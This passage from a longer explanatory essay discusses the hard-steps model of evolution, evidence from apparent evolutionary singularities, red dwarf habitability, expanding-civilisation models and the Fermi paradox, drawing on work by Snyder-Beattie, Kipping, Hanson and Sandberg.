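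Neanderthals hardly count as a second case, however, because they inherited most of their intelligence from an ancestor they shared with us. As *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* puts it, apes are "on our line", and intelligent species tend to have intelligent relatives. Neanderthals can show that the last steps from that ancestor were not very hard, but not whether the ancestor was a lucky accident.

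The hard-steps model allows for one such accident, but probably not two. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. In the five-step case, if humans were the last step, the chance that any of the other four fell within those 6 million years is about 0.5%.

### What "happened only once" proves

Biologists call an innovation that appeared only once an evolutionary singularity. The physicists Barrow and Tipler came close to treating every singularity as a hard step. They required a hard step to have happened only once and to depend on many genes. They used the second requirement to exclude features that only look unique because other lineages had them and then lost them. They reasoned that a lineage can't lose a trait built by many genes without keeping some remnant of it.

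Their rule fails if the lineage dies out. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij tested this in 2006. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he compared 23 innovations that people thought unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The supposedly unique ones were much more likely to be older than 540 million years. He also looked at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as sea snails with a shell-lip tooth for attacking prey. Among groups with a fossil record, between half and three-quarters had five species or fewer. Such small groups could easily vanish within a few hundred million years and leave only one survivor.

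Vermeij concluded that old innovations look unique mainly because evidence of other occurrences has been lost. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports that he thought convergence had probably been frequent throughout the history of life. But unique innovations would also be old if the earliest steps were the hardest. Lost evidence also explains very little about why human language looks unique, because language is so recent that few other occurrences can have disappeared without trace.

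The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* is the best example of how an apparent evolutionary singularity can turn out to have happened more than once. Plants and algae photosynthesise with plastids, such as chloroplasts, which descend from a bacterium that another cell swallowed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once. But *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bodies from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. Some biologists regard these bodies as early plastids because the cell makes proteins and sends them into the bodies.

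Biologists know of only three photosynthetic *Paulinella* species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues point out that if these amoebas had arisen and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognise their fossils as a second origin. They suggest that some puzzling early fossils, which researchers usually assign to our branch of complex cells, might come from separate mergers of simpler cells that left no descendants.

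An innovation can also be unique because the first lineage to evolve it kept out all later ones, which Conway Morris calls incumbency. A newcomer starts out clumsy and has to compete with a species that has improved for millions of years. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* applies this idea to organisms that get energy from light. Bacteria evolved two separate systems for capturing light, one based on chlorophyll and one on retinal, a molecule related to vitamin A. One system gets more energy from each unit of light and the other gets more from each unit of protein, so neither drives out the other. Together they leave little opportunity for a third to evolve. The paper argues that phototrophy evolved only twice because of this competition, not because it is difficult to evolve.

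The first appearance of an innovation may even destroy the conditions that made it possible. *The Cosmic Zoo* lists this among its models of how innovations arise, calling it "pulling up the ladder". For example, life probably began when the air had no oxygen, then produced the oxygen that now makes a second origin much less likely.

Incumbency explains why something happened only once, but not why it took so long to happen. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis may have kept out later rivals, but it faced no such incumbent when it first evolved. Even if incumbency explains all the singularities, the long gaps between them still need another cause, such as a changing environment. *Paulinella* also shows that incumbents don't always keep out newcomers, since it acquired its photosynthetic bodies when algae were already widespread.

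### What a second case would change

Our existence requires only one success at each step, so any further success is evidence without a selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues weigh this evidence by applying the fishing formula to the time in which the step could have happened again.

If *Paulinella* is a second origin of plastids, it came within roughly a billion years of the first. The chance of a second origin in that time is 63% if the expected wait is a billion years, but only 0.1% if it is a trillion. *Paulinella* is therefore strong evidence against extreme rarity, favouring the shorter wait by about 630 to 1 over a trillion years and by about 630,000 to 1 over a million billion years. If biologists had never found a second case, its absence would have been only weak evidence for extreme rarity, favouring the very long waits by 2.7 to 1.

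This works only if the second case is independent. The many origins of multicellular life, for example, don't show that complex cells evolve easily, because most of those lineages inherited complex cells from a common ancestor. Likewise, the intelligence of crows shows that vertebrate brains can readily become more intelligent, but not that vertebrate brains are common on other planets.

The most important discovery about the origin of life would be a microbe unrelated to everything else on Earth. It would show that life started here at least twice, which would make long waits for its origin very implausible. For complex cells, the most important discovery would be a fossil or living cell that came from a separate merger of simpler cells.

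If geologists confirmed that an earlier civilisation had existed at any time in the past 340 million years, the evidence would favour an expected wait for intelligence of 170 million years over one of a trillion years by about 2,500 to 1. Nobody has found such evidence, and humans are now an obstacle to another intelligent species evolving on Earth, so a second case would most likely have to come from another planet.

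## Applying the result to other stars and to the Fermi paradox

A chance of intelligence per planet becomes a number of civilisations only once someone has counted the planets. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, did this using surveys of planets around other stars. They took the observable universe to contain 2 × 10²² stars, with one planet for every five stars in a habitable zone, where a planet's surface could hold liquid water. That makes about 4 × 10²¹ such planets in the observable universe and 60 billion in the Milky Way. The expected number of technological species that have ever arisen among them is

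A = N × p

where N is the number of planets and p is the chance that one of them ever produces such a species. Frank and Sullivan left p open. The table fills it in. Its chances of 1 in 10 million and 1 in a trillion come from the earlier examples, in which five hard steps typically take 50 or 500 billion years each.

| Chance per planet | Expected number ever in the Milky Way | Expected number ever in the observable universe |
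|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 6,000 | 400 trillion |
| 1 in 60 billion | 1 | 70 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.06 | 4 billion |
| 1 in 4 × 10²¹ | almost 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | almost 0 | 0.004 |

The chance that at least one other civilisation has ever existed in a region is 1 − e^(−A), where A is the expected number of other civilisations there. If one planet in a trillion produces a civilisation, we have a 94% chance of being alone in the galaxy, but the observable universe has produced billions of other civilisations, roughly one for every 17 galaxies like ours.

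Frank and Sullivan set A to 0.01 to reach their figure of about one in 10²⁴ for the chance per planet. At that chance, there would be about a 99% probability that humanity is the only technological species in history. The existence of another becomes more likely than not only at around one in 6 × 10²¹. The figure of one in 10²⁴ is therefore better read as the point below which we are almost certainly alone, and their claim that we are not the only one if the chance is above it overstates their result.

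The hard-steps formula converts these thresholds into waiting times. Assuming all the steps are equally slow, the table gives the expected wait per step at which A falls to 1. Earth's habitable window lasts 5.3 billion years if 0.9 billion remain and 6.2 billion if 1.8 billion remain.

| Hard steps | Length of the window (billion years) | Wait that leaves one civilisation in the galaxy | Wait that leaves one in the observable universe |
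|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 290 billion years | 43 trillion years |
| 2 | 6.2 | 1 million billion years | 280 billion billion years |

If life on Earth has passed only two hard steps, each must be thousands of times slower for us to be alone in the galaxy. For us to be alone in the observable universe, the steps would have to take longer than even the limit of 10¹⁰ billion years that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set in their prior.

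These figures include every civilisation that has ever arisen, even those that no longer exist. If 6,000 civilisations had arisen at random over the galaxy's 10 billion years, each would have to last about 1.7 million years for an average of one to exist at any given moment.

The counts also assume that every planet stays habitable for as long as Earth. *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* drops that assumption, since Mars seems to have kept its surface water only briefly. Suppose 90 planets in 100 stay habitable for 0.1 billion years and the other ten for 5 billion, and that intelligence always takes 4 billion years to develop. Only 10% of the planets ever produce observers, but those ten make up about 85% of the planets that are habitable at any moment. Most of the living planets in an astronomer's survey would therefore be ones that develop intelligence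 at some point.

On this account, observers arrive late because long-lived planets are scarce. If only one in 16 of the planets that stay habitable for 4 billion years also stays habitable for 8 billion, the average planet with observers has a habitable window of 5.3 billion years, which is also the estimate for Earth. The paper proposes that growth in body size determines how quickly observers evolve, with the largest organisms doubling in mass about every 55 million years. But that rate comes from Earth alone, and nobody has measured how long other planets stay habitable.

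### Why we do not orbit a red dwarf

Red dwarfs, or M dwarfs, are small, dim stars that make up about three-quarters of all stars. A typical one lasts about a trillion years. In the hard-steps model, the chance of finishing n steps grows as the nth power of the time available, as long as the chance stays well below 1. A window 200 times as long as Earth's therefore multiplies the chance by 40,000 for two steps and by 1.6 billion for four.

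Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the advantage of red dwarf planets at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, depending on the number of steps. If these planets were as suitable as Earth, almost everyone who ever lives would orbit a red dwarf, yet we orbit a yellow star. They conclude that, if we are typical, something makes red dwarf planets more than 10,000 times less suitable, and they expect climate models to confirm this. Possible causes include violent flares and tidal locking, which keeps one side of a planet permanently facing its star.

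The size of that factor depends on counting observers who will live in the far future, since no planet has yet had a trillion years. The oldest rocky planets dated so far are about 11 billion years old, so a red dwarf planet has had at most 2.5 times as long as Earth, which gives an advantage of about 40 for four steps. The advantage also shrinks if planets become uninhabitable before their stars die. Some geologists expect a planet like Earth to become geologically inactive after 5 to 10 billion years, and a window of 10 billion years would give a factor of about 4 for two steps and 24 for five.

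Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, compared how well these explanations account for our living in about the first 0.1% of the 10 trillion years in which stars will shine, and around a star with the Sun's mass. He simulated a million stars with realistic masses and birth dates, and let each one host observers from 3 billion years after its birth. In one version, stars below some minimum mass never have observers. In another, every planet stops being able to produce them after a fixed time. He then calculated how often an observer would live at a time like ours, around a star like ours.

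| Explanation | How much worse it fits than a minimum star mass |
|---|---|
| Every planet has a limited window | 33 times |
| No observers arise anywhere after some date | about 70 times |
| Luck | about 1,600 times |

A limited window or a cut-off date can explain why we are early but not why our star is yellow, so both do badly. If planets last 10 billion years, which Kipping considers realistic, the minimum stellar mass is above 0.34 solar masses with 95% confidence, which rules out about two-thirds of stars. It is above 0.74 solar masses with 68% confidence.

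Kipping warns that a ratio of 1,600 is not the odds that red dwarfs lack observers, since someone might already think a universe with inhabited red dwarfs is far more probable because it contains more observers. He calls priors that strong dogmatic, but anyone who accepts self-indication is committed to one, and it cancels his evidence. The number of observers who orbit Sun-like stars today is the same whether or not red dwarfs have observers, so under self-indication our own star and date are not evidence about whether they do.

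Brewer and colleagues, who reject self-indication, still reach a milder conclusion. In their analysis, the probability of finding ourselves around a yellow star is the share of all observers who live around one. If red dwarfs have 99% of all observers, that probability is 1%, and if they have half, it is 50%. Our star is therefore good evidence against a large red dwarf majority, but it favours there being no observers around red dwarfs over an even split by only 2 to 1. These are shares of individuals, so yellow stars might have fewer civilisations with more people in each. Our date is also weak evidence about when observers around red dwarfs live, and most of them could live in the future.

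An even split would still imply that each red dwarf planet was thousands of times less suitable for intelligence than Earth, because red dwarf planets are more numerous and, if their windows really last a trillion years, the hard steps favour them enormously. The milder verdict therefore conflicts with the harsher one less than it seems to.

Telescope observations of the two innermost planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 are consistent with bare rock, while those of a planet further out are inconclusive. Kipping thinks the least contrived interpretation is that red dwarfs prevent life altogether, since any simple life there would have a very long time to become intelligent. That does not follow if dim red light slows the build-up of oxygen, because microbes could then thrive for tens of billions of years on a planet where animals could not breathe.

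### Why humans might be early

If planets around small stars are suitable for life after all, it is surprising both that we orbit a star like the Sun and that we appeared so early. If intelligence requires three hard steps and a planet stays habitable for 50 billion years, intelligence would evolve in the first 5 billion years on only one in a thousand of the planets where it ever evolves.

Robin Hanson and three co-authors applied this to the whole history of star formation in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They found that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, with six hard steps we would be among the earliest 11%.

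They explain our arrival date by supposing that a few civilisations expand in every direction, never stop, and prevent anyone like us from arising in the space they occupy. Anyone who evolves under an empty sky must then do so before the universe fills up. This rules out the late arrivals that the power law predicts, so a date like ours becomes ordinary.

The model has three inputs, each based on something we can observe. The exponent of the power law comes from Earth's history, with 6 as a middle value. The rate at which expanding civilisations appear comes from our own date, which the model treats as a random draw from the dates on which such civilisations start. The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. If expansion were slow, we should see altered regions that would typically look much larger than the full Moon. If it is close to the speed of light, the first light from a region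 arrives only shortly before its inhabitants do, so few observers ever see one. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky badly.

With these inputs, expanding civilisations already hold 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

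If expanding civilisations grow out of quiet ones, the model also limits how many quiet ones there can be. Even one other quiet civilisation could have arisen in our galaxy only if fewer than one in 10,000 go on to expand. One could be active there now only if fewer than one in 10 million do, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years. Searches for signals from the Milky Way are therefore likely to succeed only if civilisations at our stage almost never expand.

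The deadline explains our early date, which is puzzling partly because small stars last so long. If Kipping's stricter limit of 0.74 solar masses is right, no star with observers lasts longer than about 22 billion years. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that, with two hard steps, our date would then fall in roughly the earliest tenth, which is unusual but hardly calls for a new theory. A deadline also doesn't explain why we orbit a yellow star. And if expanding civilisations fill the universe, most people who ever live will belong to one, so anyone who finds our early date surprising should also be surprised that we don't.

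### How few launches would fill the universe

Hanson and his co-authors need the hard-steps power law, which Mills and colleagues dispute. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, does without it. He extends Hart's and Tipler's argument from the galaxy to the universe, and asks how often a galaxy would have to launch something that spreads and copies itself, such as self-replicating probes, for the universe to be full by now. The share of galaxies that such waves have reached is

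f = 1 − e^(−X)

X = λ × (t − t₀) + (4π/3) × n × λ × ∫ R(t′)³ dt′

This is the fishing formula again, with X as the expected number of waves that have reached a given galaxy. The first term counts launches from the galaxy itself, at a rate λ since the earliest possible date t₀. The second term is an integral that adds up launches elsewhere from t₀ to the present. R(t′) is the distance that a wave launched at time t′ has covered by now, allowing for the expansion of the universe, and n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. Since R is proportional to speed, waves that travel ten times as fast need about a thousandth as many launches for the same X.

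Kipping considers two values for t₀. The cautious one is Earth's age plus 2.8 billion years, the age of the universe when the oldest known rocky planets formed. The other is Earth's age alone, on the assumption that some planets formed earlier or that evolution sometimes went faster.

| Speed | Earliest launch (billion years after the Big Bang) | Launches that fill half the universe by today |
|---|---|---|
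| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 | 1 per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 | 1 per billion galaxies |

About ten times as many launches would fill 99.9% of it.

If each galaxy has 100 billion stars and one habitable-zone planet for every five stars, one launch per million galaxies is one per 2 × 10¹⁶ planets. If one planet in 10 million produces a civilisation, fewer than one civilisation in 2 billion can have launched anything of this kind, because otherwise more than half the universe would be full. If only one planet in a trillion does, the limit is one civilisation in 20,000, or one in 20 million if the waves travel at nearly the speed of light. So intelligence could be so rare that we are alone in the galaxy, and it would still be puzzling that nobody from further away has arrived.

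Several of the model's assumptions make it easier for waves of settlement to fill space. Every wave spreads forever, and no observers arise behind it. Other researchers have modelled settlement in which some colonies never send out ships, which can leave large regions empty. Kipping replies that machines would be less selective about destinations than living settlers. He defends the model's simplicity as a baseline, and it does make the result easy to check.

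Our own existence is weak evidence that the universe isn't full, because observers can arise only in galaxies that no wave has reached. Under self-sampling, we should expect to find ourselves in such a galaxy even if waves have reached 99.9% of galaxies. Under self-indication, the weight on each launch rate λ is proportional to λ × e^(−kλ), where kλ is X. This has the same form as Neal's formula for interference between civilisations and peaks when 63% of the universe is full. Kipping cautions that this treats the present date as fixed. The sky is better evidence about slow waves. Light outruns them, so if they changed how galaxies look, we should see the changes long before the waves reached us.

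### Whether the barrier lies behind us or ahead

The Great Filter is whatever keeps the number of launches so low. It can act before a planet produces anyone like us, or between our stage and a launch. In the slow-wave case, the chance that a planet produces a launch has to be below about one in 2 × 10¹⁶, and any part of that improbability that isn't in our past is still ahead of us. If hard steps alone make intelligence that rare, we would see no other civilisations even if every one survived and spread. If intelligence arises on one planet in 10 million, nearly every civilisation must fail to spread, possibly because they destroy themselves.

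Carter's argument is therefore comforting, but less so if we find evidence that a past step was easy. Suppose the five hard steps typically take 500 billion years each, and we then learn that the origin of life is quick. The chance of intelligence per planet rises about 500-fold, and the expected number of civilisations that have ever arisen in the Milky Way goes from below 0.1 to about 30. Or suppose the main barrier is equally likely to be the origin of life, a later step in our past, or something in our future. Ruling out the origin of life raises the probability that the barrier is in our future from a third to a half.

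Life on Mars could be such a discovery, but only if it began independently. Meteorites carry rock between Mars and Earth, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life on Mars shares an ancestor with ours. In their model, an earlier start for life is two to seven times more probable than a late one, and Mars may have been habitable 100 million years before Earth had oceans. Related microbes would show that life can travel between planets, but would leave open how hard it is for life to start. Microbes with a different genetic system would be much worse news, because they would suggest that life began separately on each planet.

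The researcher Katja Grace has argued that self-indication puts the filter ahead of us even without any such discovery. Compare two theories on which exactly one civilisation in some large region spreads. On the first, only that civilisation reaches our stage, while on the second, a thousand reach our stage and 999 fail to spread. We would see the same sky on both theories, but the second has a thousand times as many people in our position, so self-indication favours it by a thousand to one. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* notes the same effect, with self-indication favouring theories in proportion to the number of quiet civilisations per expanding one.

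Rejecting self-indication doesn't necessarily restore the comfort. Under self-sampling, the two theories are equally likely if the reference class contains only civilisations at our stage. If it also contains the vast population of the civilisation that spreads, people at our stage make up about a thousand times as large a share of everyone on the second theory, and the odds are again about a thousand to one in its favour. This reasoning is related to the Doomsday argument, and people who find that argument absurd will distrust this one too. Even if it is sound, it shows only that most civilisations at our stage don't spread. They may die out, or they may find interstellar travel too hard or not worth the trouble.

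### Whether the silence needs explaining

All of this matters less if the lack of evidence for other civilisations isn't surprising. The absence of radio signals is hardly surprising, because by one estimate that Kipping cites, searches for alien technology have so far covered the equivalent of a large bathtub of water out of all the Earth's oceans. Hart's argument from the absence of visitors is harder to dismiss this way, but it still starts from an expectation that the galaxy should have produced other civilisations.

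That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect now:

N = R × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × f꜀ × L

Here R is the number of stars that form each year, fₚ is the fraction with planets, and nₑ is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three factors are the fractions of such planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. L is how long a civilisation stays detectable.

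Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, object to multiplying a single best guess for each factor. In their illustration, nine unknown factors each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation per star, or an average of 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, and the probability of an empty galaxy is then less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes low together, a possibility that the midpoints leave out.

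They then collected published estimates of the seven Drake factors and recombined them at random. A few very optimistic combinations raised the average to 53 million civilisations, but the median was 100. Although the researchers behind the estimates were mostly optimistic, the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy was below one in 30% of cases, and in 10% it was low enough for us to be alone in the observable universe.

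Sandberg and colleagues consider these published ranges too narrow, especially for the origin of life, where they think our uncertainty spans at least 200 orders of magnitude. With their own ranges, the probability that we are alone in the galaxy rises to 52%, and in the observable universe to 38%. They conclude that no special mechanism is needed to explain the silence, and that it is not a good reason for pessimism about humanity's survival.

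The general point about best guesses is sound, but the percentages depend on how far the low tail extends, as they did in the work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. The two results are not independent, because Sandberg and Drexler co-wrote both papers, which support the long tail by comparing the origin of life to a blind search through the possible shapes of a protein.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, follow Whitmire in counting humanity as evidence. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe were below 0.051, the chance of there being even one would be under 5%, so they exclude all such values from the distribution. In their reconstruction of the calculation by Sandberg and colleagues, excluding these values lowers the probability that we are alone in the galaxy from 48% to 32%, and in the observable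 universe from 26% to 2.4%.

The limit doesn't strictly require Whitmire's reasoning, since under the rule that Brewer and colleagues defend, our existence is also evidence against theories on which observers would probably never arise. But that rule applies to the whole universe, so Baak and Snoek's 2.4% no longer holds if the universe is much larger than the part we can observe.
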